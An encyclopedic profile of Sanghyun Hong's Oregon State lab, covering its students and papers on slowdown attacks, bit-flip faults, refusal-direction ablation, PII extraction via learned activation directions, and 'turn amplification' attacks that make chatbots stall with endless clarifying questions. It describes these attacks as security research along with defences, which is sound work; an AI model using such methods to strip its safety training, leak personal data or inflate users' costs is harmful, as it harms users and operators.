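# Sanghyun Hong's Secure AI Systems Lab at Oregon State University and its students

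## The lab, its people and its turn to language models

Sanghyun Hong is a computer scientist at Oregon State University. His research group studies how machine-learning systems in use fail because of attacks or hardware errors, and how to make them withstand both. Early on, the group mostly studied image and text models that engineers had compressed or sped up to use less computation. Since about 2024, it has worked increasingly on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Developers then usually tune these models to follow instructions.

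### Hong's career and the lab's aims

Hong was a lead researcher on projects with LG Electronics during his military service, between 2010 and 2013, according to the homepage he kept as a student. He received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Seoul National University in 2015, then completed a doctorate under Tudor Dumitraș at the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2021.

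Hong's dissertation was about attacks on the computer that runs a neural network, whereas much research on attacking networks concerns their inputs, such as an image with a few altered pixels. A biography from the computing association USENIX, *Sanghyun Hong, University of Maryland, College Park and Maryland Cybersecurity Center (MC2)*, gives two examples of the attacks he studied: Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, and side channels, which reveal what a program is doing through traces such as its use of the processor's cache. The title of his 2021 talk at USENIX's Enigma conference, "A Sound Mind in a Vulnerable Body", summarises the idea that an accurate, well-trained network can still fail because of the computer that runs it.

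He is now an assistant professor in Oregon State's School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and describes himself as an "AI-hacker". He is not currently accepting new students, according to his university staff profile, *Sanghyun Hong*.

The lab's name is slightly uncertain. Oregon State University names Hong as director of the Secure-AI Systems Laboratory in *Advancing hardware-software codesign for AI-enabled systems*, and Hong's page on the code-sharing site GitHub links to an account called Secure-AI-Systems-Group. However, an aggregator's profile of his student Zachary Coalson names a Trustworthy and Responsible AI Lab (TRUE). It is unclear whether Hong renamed the lab, and the group's 2026 papers list only the university as their affiliation.

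The same university article, which dates from about 2023, gives Hong's goal as efficient, trustworthy and socially responsible AI systems, and sets out a programme he calls "Triple Wins". Security here means carrying out a model's computation securely. Efficiency means designing hardware and software together so that the computation uses fewer resources. Robustness is used more narrowly than usual to mean that these savings should survive an attack. For example, a model on a phone might save battery by doing less work on easy inputs. An attacker who makes every input look hard removes that saving, even if all the answers stay correct. The lab's interest in attacks on efficiency goes back to a paper Hong co-wrote in 2021 and continues in its work on chatbots.

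### Students and collaborators

The most complete list of members is from Hong's homepage in April 2024, so some of them will have left or changed status since. It had thirteen current students: five doctoral, one master's, and seven others, nearly all undergraduates. Two of the undergraduates went on to lead much of the lab's work on language models.

Zachary Coalson is the clearest case. He was still an undergraduate when he became first author of a 2023 paper on slowing down text models that save computation by stopping early. He is now a doctoral student. ML Anthology's *Coalson, Zachary* lists four of his papers with Hong. After the slowdown paper, he worked on corrupting the data that guides automated searches for network designs, then on more efficient navigation for robots that follow spoken or written directions, and then, in IF-Guide, on making LLMs less toxic. In *Fail-Closed Alignment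 for Large Language Models* (2026), he and Hong propose a way of training models to keep refusing harmful requests when part of the refusal mechanism fails.

Leo Marchyok was also an undergraduate on the 2024 list, and by then was already second author of a paper on tampering with pre-trained models so that they give away more about the data that others later train them on. He and Coalson are equal first authors of a study of how models leak personal details, which Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, carried out with researchers in South Korea. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.)

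Derek Lilienthal came to research from software engineering. *An ARCS Scholar's Quest to Build Safer AI* (2025), a profile by ARCS Foundation Oregon, which supports science students, describes the first year of his doctorate on the privacy and security of LLMs. At the time, he was also working part-time at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, building AI applications for US government agencies. He said he wanted to improve the safety of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answer questions.

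Gabriel Ritter, a doctoral student whom Hong advises jointly with Rakesh Bobba, is second author of the 2023 slowdown paper. Tahmid Prato was also listed as a doctoral student in computer science. Hoang Le, who finished a master's degree in 2023, co-authored *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper on poisoning part of a model's training data to make it reveal secrets from the rest.

Outside the group, the most frequent partner is Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whose papers of 2019 and 2021 did much to establish that language models memorise and repeat their training data. He and Hong share at least eight papers between 2022 and 2025, four of them also with Alexey Kurakin, and Coalson and Hong thank him for advice on their 2026 defence. The other ties are thinner or newer:

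- Sooel Son, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is co-author of two papers on personal data leaking from language models, in 2025 and 2026.
- Bo Fang, at the University of Texas at Arlington, worked on an attack that removes a model's safeguards by flipping a few bits in memory, and on a study of chatbots that never finish a task, *Asking Forever* (2026), by Coalson, Fang and Hong.
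- Stefan Lee is co-author of the navigation paper, whose first author, Dongwoo Kang, was another undergraduate on the 2024 list.
- Bobba, an associate professor whom Oregon State University's *AI for Cybersecurity* page places alongside Hong in that research area, appears on one joint paper, the slowdown study of 2023.

The lab's funding comes from companies and fellowships. All three 2026 papers on language models acknowledge a Google Faculty Research Award and Samsung's START research programme. Coalson has the GEM Fellowship and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The Google award is presumably the one that Oregon State University announced in 2023, which would mean that a grant for studying the risks of releasing compressed models to devices such as phones has helped pay for research on chatbots. That award was worth up to $60,000, and Hong was one of six cybersecurity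 researchers in the country to receive it that year.

### How far the agenda has moved

Counting titles gives a rough measure of the change. The CSAuthors bibliography *Sanghyun Hong* had 64 entries in June 2026. The table shows how many of their titles name language models, and separates out tools that use an LLM to help chart designers, since those are unrelated to security.

| Year | Entries | Language models in the title | Of these, visualization tools |
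|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 2026 (to June) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The trend is clear enough, but the figures are less reliable than they look. The 2026 figure rests on only four entries, and the year was only half over. The bibliography lists preprints alongside their published versions, so one of the visualization tools counts in both 2024 and 2025. The count also relies on titles, which don't always reflect what a paper covers. It leaves out the 2023 slowdown paper, whose title names BERT, an older model that classifies text rather than writing it. It also leaves out a 2025 survey of watermarks for AI-generated content.

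The 64 entries also include papers outside the lab's agenda. Hong has written a long series of papers with Noseong Park and Kookjin Lee on differential equations and forecasting, including tsunami warning, and outside groups led many of the others. Excluding the visualization tools, eight titles from 2024 onwards are about language models. Coalson is first or joint first author of five of them, so the lab's turn to LLMs is real but owes a great deal to one student's work.

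The lab's work on language models also carries over more of Hong's earlier questions, about how much computation a model uses and how memory faults affect it, than the titles suggest. *Asking Forever*, by Coalson and his co-authors, begins its background discussion with Hong's 2021 demonstration that small changes to an input can force an energy-saving image model to run its full computation. One of the attacks the paper tests relies on flipped bits in memory, the subject of Hong's hardware research in Maryland. The attention to a model's internal workings is new, and explaining it requires some vocabulary.

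### Terms for reading the experiments

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Asking Forever*, for instance, the attacker wants to run up a chatbot operator's bill. They can alter the model by retraining it before release or corrupting it in memory, but they can't control what users type, and each reply has to look harmless. These details determine which defences are relevant. A filter for suspicious prompts is useless here because the attacker sends none.

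White-box access means that an attacker or auditor can read a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes internally. Marchyok and colleagues assume that the attacker has this access but cannot see the training data. White-box access is a realistic assumption for models that anyone can download from a public repository. It is much less realistic for a commercial model that outsiders can use only by sending prompts and reading replies, which is called black-box access. White-box results on downloadable models can still reveal a weakness that closed models share, but they do not show that an outsider could exploit it in a closed model.

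As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is like a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where inputs that the model treats alike tend to lie near each other. An activation direction is a direction in this space that tracks or causes some behaviour.

Refusal is the standard example. To estimate its direction, Coalson and Hong describe a method called difference-in-means, which Andy Arditi and colleagues applied to refusal in 2024. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests that it refuses and on a set of harmless ones that it answers, records the activations h at a given layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

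r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

So far r is only a correlation. It might track the topic of the requests, or their tone, and have no influence on whether the model refuses. Two interventions test for cause. In the first, the researcher adds r to the activations while the model reads harmless requests, replacing h with h + r, and sees whether it starts refusing them. In the second, the researcher removes whatever part of the activation points along r while the model reads harmful requests:

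h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

Here h · r is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along r, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. If the activation had only two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), adding the direction would give (4, 4) and removing it would give (0, 4). The second coordinate stays the same in both cases, which is why the operation can change one behaviour and leave most others alone. If the model now answers requests that it used to refuse, the direction helped cause the refusals.

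Steering means adding or removing a direction to change what the model does. It doesn't change the weights, and it lasts only as long as someone keeps intervening in the computation. It therefore requires control over the running system as well as white-box access, which is why researchers often use it as a diagnostic experiment. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to build it into the weights.

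A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work through the prompt, for example by presenting the request as role-play or disguising its wording. Some use the model's internal values to search for a wording that works, which requires white-box access, while others need only the model's replies.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Coalson and Hong, like most researchers in the area, use a second model to classify each reply as harmful or not. The rate depends on that model's classifications, on which attacks the researchers chose and on how much effort they put into them, so it doesn't estimate how often a model gives harmful answers in ordinary use. A model that refuses everything would have a low rate, so Coalson and Hong also report how often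 each model complies with harmless requests, including some that merely sound dangerous.

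## Tests of efficient models and of memory faults

Hong brought three subjects with him from Maryland, and all three have continued at Oregon State. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), which he wrote with four co-authors, was about hardware attacks on a network's stored weights, where changing a few well-chosen values can cause huge drops in accuracy. In *A Panda?* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Hong, Kaya and colleagues altered images so that energy-saving models lost their savings. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) was about quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. Hong and his co-authors trained models so that the rounding errors from quantization triggered behaviour an attacker wanted. At Oregon State, the work on energy-saving models moved to text models in 2023, the interest in compression led to a study of models released on users' devices,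 and since 2024 the lab has worked on memory faults in language models.

### Early exits and how to defeat them

An ordinary neural network puts every input through all its layers. A multi-exit model has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached to its inner layers. Each exit makes a prediction from what the model has computed so far, and if that prediction is confident enough, the model returns it and skips the remaining layers. With two possible answers, a split of 97% to 3% would usually be enough to stop, but an even split would not. Hong co-wrote the 2019 paper on Shallow-Deep Networks, one of the multi-exit designs he later attacked.

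A 12-layer model that exits at layer 4 on average does a third of the full computation. If an attacker can alter the inputs so that every one runs to layer 12, the operator needs three times as much computation as planned.

To compare such losses across models, Hong and colleagues defined efficacy as the area under a curve that plots the share of test inputs that have exited against the share of the full computation spent. Efficacy is close to 1 when most inputs exit almost immediately and 0 when none exit early. It roughly equals one minus the average share of computation used, so the 12-layer model above would go from about 0.67 to 0.

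On two datasets of small images, their attack reduced efficacy by 90–100% with pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. They also tested a model split between a small device and the cloud, where the saving matters more than usual. The device sends an image to the cloud only when the prediction at its own exit has low confidence. For one dataset, it normally sent 5% of images, but under attack it sent 96%, which raised the average delay from about 0.5 to 11 milliseconds. The attacker needed about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre processor to prepare each image. The paper's main figure, a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification of latency, compares the victim's added delay with this preparation time.

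Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could still slow a model down by swapping words for near-synonyms. Their attacker can submit text to a multi-exit model and wants to raise its running costs or make it respond more slowly than the operator promised. Their attack, WAFFLE, favours substitutions that bring every exit's prediction closer to an even split between the possible answers.

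The even split is the main difference from earlier attacks on text models. Those attacks try to cause wrong answers, but a confident model stops just as early when it is wrong as when it is right. On one task, a standard attack called TextFooler raised a model's efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40 while cutting its accuracy from 92% to 67%.

Coalson and colleagues tested three ways of deciding when to stop with two 12-layer language models, BERT and ALBERT, on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. The table gives the results for QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The slowdown figures are for the stronger of two versions of WAFFLE.

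| Method | When it stops | Efficacy on normal text | After TextFooler | After WAFFLE | Accuracy, normal text to WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | One exit is confident enough | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 88% to 62% |
| PABEE | Enough exits have agreed | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 91% to 51% |
| PastFuture | Past exits and estimates of later ones are confident enough | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 92% to 58% |

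On the altered texts, PastFuture used about 11 of its 12 layers on average, up from about 6. Running time increased less. On a single graphics processor, DeeBERT took between 21% and 38% longer on the altered texts, depending on the task. That is a real slowdown, but well short of the threefold increase in the simple example, partly because these models had been saving only a third to a half of their work.

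Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable. PastFuture lost the most efficacy in absolute terms, but it also started with the most. On another task, MRPC, all three methods lost between 70% and 75% of their efficacy, and the simplest had no advantage. DeeBERT ran on BERT while the other two ran on ALBERT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the underlying model.

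How much the attacker needs to know is a bigger question for real systems. Even the version of WAFFLE that the paper treats as black-box scores each substitution by the predictions of all the exits, which users of an ordinary service wouldn't see. A more realistic attacker would train a substitute model, prepare texts that slow it, and hope they also slow the target. When the two models shared a design and differed only in their training run, this worked about half as well as attacking the target directly. When the substitute was BERT and the target ALBERT, efficacy fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on one task but only from 0.22 to 0.21 on another. The simplest attack, putting the same ordinary word in front of every film review, reduced efficacy by 9%.

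The number of words changed was unrelated to how much a text slowed the model. The effect of the changes on the sentence seemed to matter more. Of 100 altered texts the researchers examined, 84 had a subject that no longer agreed with its verb, and 31 had a changed name. But texts from the standard attacks, which caused little slowdown, had much the same errors, so bad grammar can't fully explain the slowdown.

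The usual defence, adversarial training, adds attacked examples to the training data, but it was close to useless here. The retrained models already ran almost to the end on normal text, with an efficacy of 0.04, so the attack could not slow them down further. With a looser stopping rule, one model recovered an efficacy of 0.65, but its accuracy on a two-answer task was 53%, little better than guessing. The trade-off was milder in the earlier work on images, where adversarial training kept efficacy under attack at about 0.32, against 0.01 for the undefended model, but reduced it on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61.

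Cleaning up the text first did help. The researchers had ChatGPT correct 50 altered texts from each of two tasks before giving them to PastFuture. The average exit moved back from layer 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy rose by 12 and 24 percentage points, respectively. Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, left the average exit almost unchanged, and the paper does not establish what ChatGPT removed that Grammarly missed. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning takes longer than the multi-exit model needs to answer. Using a large model to protect a small model's savings therefore makes little sense as a practical defence unless the large model is running anyway.

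Neither study attacked a service in use, and both dealt with models that choose from a fixed set of answers. A chatbot's computing costs also depend on how much it writes, and the lab's later attack raises those costs by prolonging conversations. The group has since tried building an efficient system itself. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) applies the same principle to the lab's work on robot navigation, using less computation on inputs that need less.

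### Compressed copies and automated design

Early exits do not reduce a model's size, so companies that want to run a model on a phone usually compress it and keep the full version on their servers. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined what attackers can learn about the full model from the compressed one.

Their attacker wants the server's model to misclassify an image, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter. The attacker can only send images to the server and see the results, and sending thousands of slightly different ones is slow and likely to get an account banned. But the attacker has full access to the copy on the phone. If the two models make similar mistakes, the attacker can do most of the work on the copy.

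Across 19 on-device models made with six methods, the forms of compression that took the least work helped the attacker most. Without a copy of the model, the attack needed between about 2,600 and 3,000 queries per image on average and succeeded 28–38% of the time. With a copy quantized to 8 bits, it took fewer than 15 queries and always succeeded. Pruning, which deletes the less important connections, helped the attacker about as much. A small model of a different design, trained from scratch, helped much less. In one case, the attack took 656 queries and succeeded 87% of the time, roughly what the attacker could have achieved by training their own substitute. Training a separate model is therefore safer for the company but requires the extra training that compression was meant to avoid.

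Hong and colleagues then tried the attack on two commercial services. The on-device models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge were functionally identical to the server versions, so the attack succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the query attack did no better with the on-device model than without it (20% success against 23%). The researchers had to reconstruct an approximation of Google's model from its file format, and the cloud version accepted only images with whole-number pixel values, so rounding erased many of the attack's small changes. Neither obstacle was a security measure, so although the laboratory result shows that a compressed copy can be dangerous, the danger in a particular product may depend on incidental details such as its file format.

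Their defence, similarity-unpairing, trains the on-device model further to make it less similar to the server's. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction. According to the introduction, attacks transfer 50–80% less often and need 2 to 10 times as many queries, while according to the abstract, they transfer up to 90% less often and need 10 to 100 times as many.

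Software can also design efficient models. In neural architecture search, a program tries many arrangements of layers and keeps the one that performs best on a dataset. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, considered an attacker who tampers with that dataset to make the search settle on a poor design, for example by posting altered images online for the victim to collect. To isolate the effect on the design, the researchers ran the search on tampered images and then trained the resulting network on clean ones.

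This first version of the paper tested one search method on one image dataset, and the purpose-built attack failed. Even with 10% of the images altered, the designs reached about 97.1% accuracy, the same as with random noise and almost the same as with clean data (97.2%). A much cruder attack, which gave 5% of the images random wrong labels, worked better and lowered accuracy to 96.2%. Designs picked at random averaged 96.9%, so the search improved accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points on clean data. The mislabelling was enough to erase that gain, although the results varied a good deal over the five runs.

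The journal version, by Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025), extends the test to four search methods and four attacks and reaches a similar conclusion. Accuracy fell only slightly, but even a small drop can cancel most of the benefit of the search. The attacks had the most effect on methods that train candidate networks during the search. Methods that skip this training were the least affected, but their designs were about as good as randomly chosen ones. Searching on unrelated data, such as images of handwritten digits, could still lead to better accuracy, which suggests that the search relies less on its data than users might assume.

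### Faults in stored weights

Parameter corruption changes a finished model's stored weights, through a memory fault or an attacker's interference, while data poisoning and altered inputs leave the finished model intact. The damage depends heavily on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.50000006 if its last bit flips. If the leading bit of its exponent flips, it becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, large enough to outweigh everything else in the layer. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip changes it by at most about half its range.

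An attacker can look for the most damaging bits to corrupt, whereas cosmic rays and ageing hardware corrupt bits at random. PrisonBreak (2024), to which the lab contributed, showed that corrupting a few weights can undo a language model's safety training. Researchers had generally thought that neural networks tolerate random faults well, mostly based on evidence from classification models.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) tested that belief on LLMs. They simulated faults in calculations and in memory, one per run, at random positions in the layers that do most of the computing. For memory faults, they flipped two bits in the same weight, because modern data-centre processors have error-correcting memory that repairs single flipped bits. They injected more than 13 million faults, mainly into models with 7 or 8 billion parameters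 from Meta, Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics, translation and summaries.

Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the same model without a fault, and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model, task and fault. These figures apply only when a fault has happened. The chance of one is tiny for any single reply but grows with the number of machines and replies. An average loss of 2% is still surprisingly large for one damaged value among billions, and Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy scores understate the loss because the text itself often got noticeably worse.

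Memory faults did more harm than faults in calculations. Tasks that required writing suffered more than multiple-choice questions. In a multiple-choice test, the model scores each option, and a fault changes the result only if it changes which option scores highest. When a model writes, each wrong word becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. However, models that wrote out their reasoning step by step were more reliable on reasoning problems, since they could sometimes recover from a corrupted word before reaching the answer.

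Two later studies by other groups look more closely at where a fault occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that the stage of inference at which a fault occurs has a dominant effect, and that measuring only the final result is not enough for tasks such as mathematics and writing code. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault, which an accuracy score would record only as a wrong answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) measures how vulnerable each type of graphics processor instruction is. The software simulation in the 2025 study could not distinguish instruction types because it changed only weights and layer outputs.

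The lab has also tried to train networks that tolerate corrupted weights. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) starts from the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. At a point where training has settled, a small change δ to the weights w raises the loss L by approximately:

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a single weight, the formula reduces to half the curvature times the square of the change. If the weight shifts by 0.5, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.25, while a curvature of 0.2 raises it by 0.025. Hessian-aware training is therefore meant to find weights that give a low loss and lie in a flat region, where errors in the weights raise the loss less.

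Other researchers had already developed training methods that favour flat regions, usually to improve accuracy on new data. None of the existing methods tested in the paper made models more resilient to flipped bits. One likely reason is that the formula holds only for small changes, and a flip in an exponent causes a large one. With the lab's version, a weight had to change more before the model seriously lost accuracy. The experiments extend to models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but these models are still very different from LLMs.

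Training of this kind would be most useful on hardware with the least protection. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that old or limited hardware often has no error correction, so single bit flips that a data centre would repair go uncorrected. The random-fault study assumed protected memory, so its averages may be too optimistic for a language model running on a cheap or ageing device.

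## Experiments on private data leaks and running costs in language models

In February 2026, the lab released two papers on failures that are easy to miss because the model's text stays fluent. One is about models that reveal personal details from their training data, and the other is about models that keep asking the user questions instead of finishing the task. In both, the lab used much the same method to find an activation direction behind the behaviour in each layer of the model.

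### Finding a direction for rare behaviour

Difference-in-means, the subtraction used to find a refusal direction, needs one set of prompts that reliably produces a behaviour and another that doesn't. Harmful and harmless requests work for refusal. But models seldom leak personal details or stall on a task in ordinary use, so most of the averaged activations are unrelated to leaking or stalling.

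A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose a behaviour shifts the activations by a vector d whenever it occurs, and that it occurs for a share p of the first set of prompts and a share q of the second. If the two sets differ in no other way, the subtraction gives:

(p − q) d

For refusal, p is close to 1 and q is close to 0, so the result is close to d. If the first set produces a leak 2% of the time and the second 1% of the time, the result is only 0.01d, which any difference in topic or style between the two sets could easily outweigh.

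Marchyok and colleagues also point out that leaking has no obvious opposite to subtract. They tried a workaround on 400 personal details that a model had written. For each detail, they compared the context in which the model was most likely to write it with the context in which it was least likely, and used the difference as a direction. Adding that direction should have made the detail more likely, but in nearly half the cases it became less likely, and most of the changes were close to zero.

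In both papers, the researchers therefore learn the direction by optimization. They start with a random vector, add it to the model's activations and measure how probable the unwanted text has become. They then adjust the vector over thousands of examples to make that text more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The examples also come from language models, so the method doesn't need the target model's training data.

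Subtraction can still work for leaks that happen often enough. *The Model's Tell* (2026) studies attacks that make a model reveal protected text, and finds a direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. It calls this only a "leakage-related direction" because the direction may also reflect other factors that accompany a leak. The same caution applies to an optimized direction.

### Personal details from training data

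Two earlier papers with members of the lab studied leaks without looking for directions inside the model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) showed that an attacker can tamper with a pre-trained model so that, once a victim trains it further on private data, outsiders can tell whether a given record was in that data. On one set of personal details, the tampering raised the share of records correctly identified from 4.9% to 87.4%, with false alarms held at 1%.

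In *Private Investigator* (USENIX Security 2025), Keum, Shin and colleagues used a substitute model to search for prompts that draw out personal details, then tried them on a target model they could only query. They extracted up to 5,087 more names, 1,254 more email addresses and 634 more phone numbers than earlier attacks.

UniLeak, the white-box method of Marchyok and colleagues, adds a learned direction to attacks like these. The researchers trained copies of GPT-Neo (only 125 million parameters), Phi-2 and Llama3-8B on two collections of emails. Enron holds more than 500,000 messages that became public after the company's collapse, and TREC holds about 174,000 messages between members of the World Wide Web Consortium.

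Each attack produced 200,000 passages. An attack's score was the number of different names, email addresses or phone numbers in its passages that also appeared in the training emails. The researchers tried UniLeak with Private Investigator's prompts and with plain sampling, in which the model writes from an empty prompt.

UniLeak found more items than the attack it was added to in 27 of 36 comparisons and fewer in the other nine. The largest gain was for Llama3-8B trained on Enron, where the number of names found rose from 38,411 to 51,810. The table gives examples of gains and losses.

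| Model and emails | Type of detail | Attack | Without UniLeak | With UniLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Enron | Names | Private Investigator | 38,411 | 51,810 |
| Phi-2, Enron | Email addresses | Plain sampling | 4,841 | 6,542 |
| GPT-Neo, TREC | Email addresses | Plain sampling | 716 | 729 |
| Llama3-8B, Enron | Email addresses | Plain sampling | 7,944 | 4,472 |
| Llama3-8B, TREC | Email addresses | Private Investigator | 3,840 | 273 |

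Marchyok and colleagues write that a few cases "show no improvement", which understates a 93% fall. Still, an auditor would run several attacks and combine the results, and each attack recovered between 1% and 13% of details that no other attack found.

The gain in names is also weaker evidence of memorisation than its size suggests. The researchers retrained GPT-Neo with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence a model. With plain sampling on TREC, the number of email addresses fell from 716 to 25, but the number of names fell only from 4,017 to 3,376. The most likely explanation is that a model can match a common name by chance but will rarely guess a full email address. If steering makes a model write more names of every kind, chance matches will rise too. The increase in email addresses from Phi-2 is smaller but is more convincing evidence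 of memorisation.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that models memorise personal details as much as such studies suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, they re-examined leaks in 32 languages and found that many apparent successes came from prompts that resembled the answer. This criticism applies less to UniLeak, whose prompts are blank or a single token. But they also found very few genuine leaks when models wrote without such cues. The models in the UniLeak study had just been trained on the emails (for four passes, in the case of GPT-Neo and Llama3-8B), so they were much more likely than a general-purpose model to have memorised them.

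It is also unclear whether the direction has much to do with memory. Varying the share of real details in the text used to learn it had no consistent effect on the number of leaks. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects features common to real and invented details. It may therefore be better described as a direction for writing personal details, some of which the model has memorised.

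An operator can also use the same direction as a defence by subtracting it while the model is running. The researchers tested this only on GPT-Neo, the smallest model. Among the tests in which the model still wrote normal text, the largest drop was 3,562 records, when names extracted from the Enron model by plain sampling fell 16%, from 21,651 to 18,089. With Private Investigator's prompts, names extracted on TREC fell by more than half, from 4,399 to 1,951. On Enron, the same prompts extracted 366 names instead of 21,884, but the text became degenerate.

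With plain sampling on Enron, differential privacy cut the number of leaked email addresses from 2,428 to 91, while the subtraction cut it only to 2,174. But differential privacy made the model's text much worse. The subtraction also protects against a weaker attacker than the one UniLeak assumes. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the subtraction, so it is only useful to a company that keeps the model on its own servers.

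Other groups have tried more selective interventions. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also steers activations, but uses a gate to control when the correction applies. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal circuits involved in leaks persist after existing defences, and their method, *PATCH*, alters those circuits. Combined with differential privacy, it reduced the share of details recovered to as little as 0.01%. Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared four broader approaches and found that methods applied after training generally gave a more consistent balance between privacy and performance. Differential privacy greatly reduced leaks in some settings but could make training unstable.

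### Conversations that never finish

The attack in *Asking Forever* increases the number of replies, while the lab's 2023 attack on text models increased the computation behind each answer. Coalson, Fang and Hong define turn amplification as a conversation that continues after the model should have fully dealt with the user's original request. The model prolongs the conversation by asking for clarification, which is often good behaviour, so no single reply looks wrong.

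Long conversations are expensive because a chatbot rereads the whole history before each reply. If each turn adds 100 tokens, the model processes 100 tokens on the first turn, 200 on the second and 1,000 on the tenth:

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5,500

A single turn would have needed 100. Ten times as many turns therefore means 55 times as many tokens to read.

To measure the effect, Coalson and colleagues built an audit from 250 general requests and 250 school-level maths problems that a model would normally answer in one reply. They tested four models with between 3 and 22 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama3-8B, Falcon3-10B and Mistral-22B. After each reply, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, checked whether the original request had a complete answer, correct or not. If it didn't, the same model wrote the user's next message. The simulated user cooperatively answered the chatbot's questions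 in both versions of the test, and in one it also demanded a full answer every time. Conversations stopped after ten turns.

Unaltered models nearly always finished in one turn. Steering multiplied the number of turns by 8.6 on average and by up to 9.9, and the number of input tokens by 88.2 on average and by up to 200.1. The audit had a ten-turn cap, so 9.9 is close to the highest figure it could have produced. The researchers stopped steering after the ninth reply to give the model a chance to answer.

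The 200.1-fold increase depends heavily on a small baseline. It appears to come from Mistral-22B with general requests and the demanding user, where the attack raised the average input from 38 tokens to about 7,650. With the cooperative user, the same model's average input rose only 15-fold, from 419 tokens to about 6,400. The attacked conversations were of similar length in both cases, but a few unattacked conversations with the cooperative user were probably long and raised that baseline.

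Coalson and colleagues estimate that a conversation would cost 9.6 times as much on average if an output token costs five times as much as an input token. This average is more useful than either maximum, but it assumes that every reread token is billed at full price. Many services can cache text they have already processed, which would make the increase smaller.

On Mistral-22B with general requests, a plain system message (standing instructions that the operator gives the model) prolonged conversations more than steering did. Telling the model to ask questions instead of answering led to 9.4 turns with the cooperative user and 9.6 with the demanding one, compared with 8.1 and 9.0 for steering. An attacker who can steer a running model could probably edit its instructions too, with much less effort. Across all the models, however, steering did better on average. The system message and a third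 method, which began every reply with a request to clarify, raised the number of turns by a factor of only 5.0 to 5.8.

The researchers also built the behaviour into the weights of two models. Retraining less than 1% of the parameters increased the number of turns by a factor of 6.6 to 9.2. Corrupting at most 25 bits of the parameters had a weaker effect, and Llama3-8B averaged 2.7 turns on general requests and 1.5 on maths. The retrained models gave a usable final answer to at most four of the 250 maths problems, so users would soon complain even if each reply looked harmless.

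Existing defences against rising costs mostly look for unusual prompts or overlong replies, and turn amplification needs neither. Coalson and colleagues tried two defences of their own on Llama3-8B. Instructing the model to answer directly did not help against steering, as conversations averaged 8.9 turns with the instruction and 8.5 without it, but it shortened conversations under the bit-flip attack from 2.7 turns to 1.7. Putting five examples of direct answers before each conversation reduced the average under steering to 6.5 turns. But the examples also made ordinary questions use 58 times as many input tokens, so this defence adds much of the expense it is meant to prevent. A service could also limit how many clarifying questions its chatbot asks in a row, which would add little expense but might frustrate users with complicated requests.

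### Simulated and real users

The simulated user in the audit always keeps replying, even when a person might leave the conversation. Coalson and colleagues say they are measuring a model's tendency to prolong conversations, not predicting whether people would respond, but the cost estimates depend on people responding.

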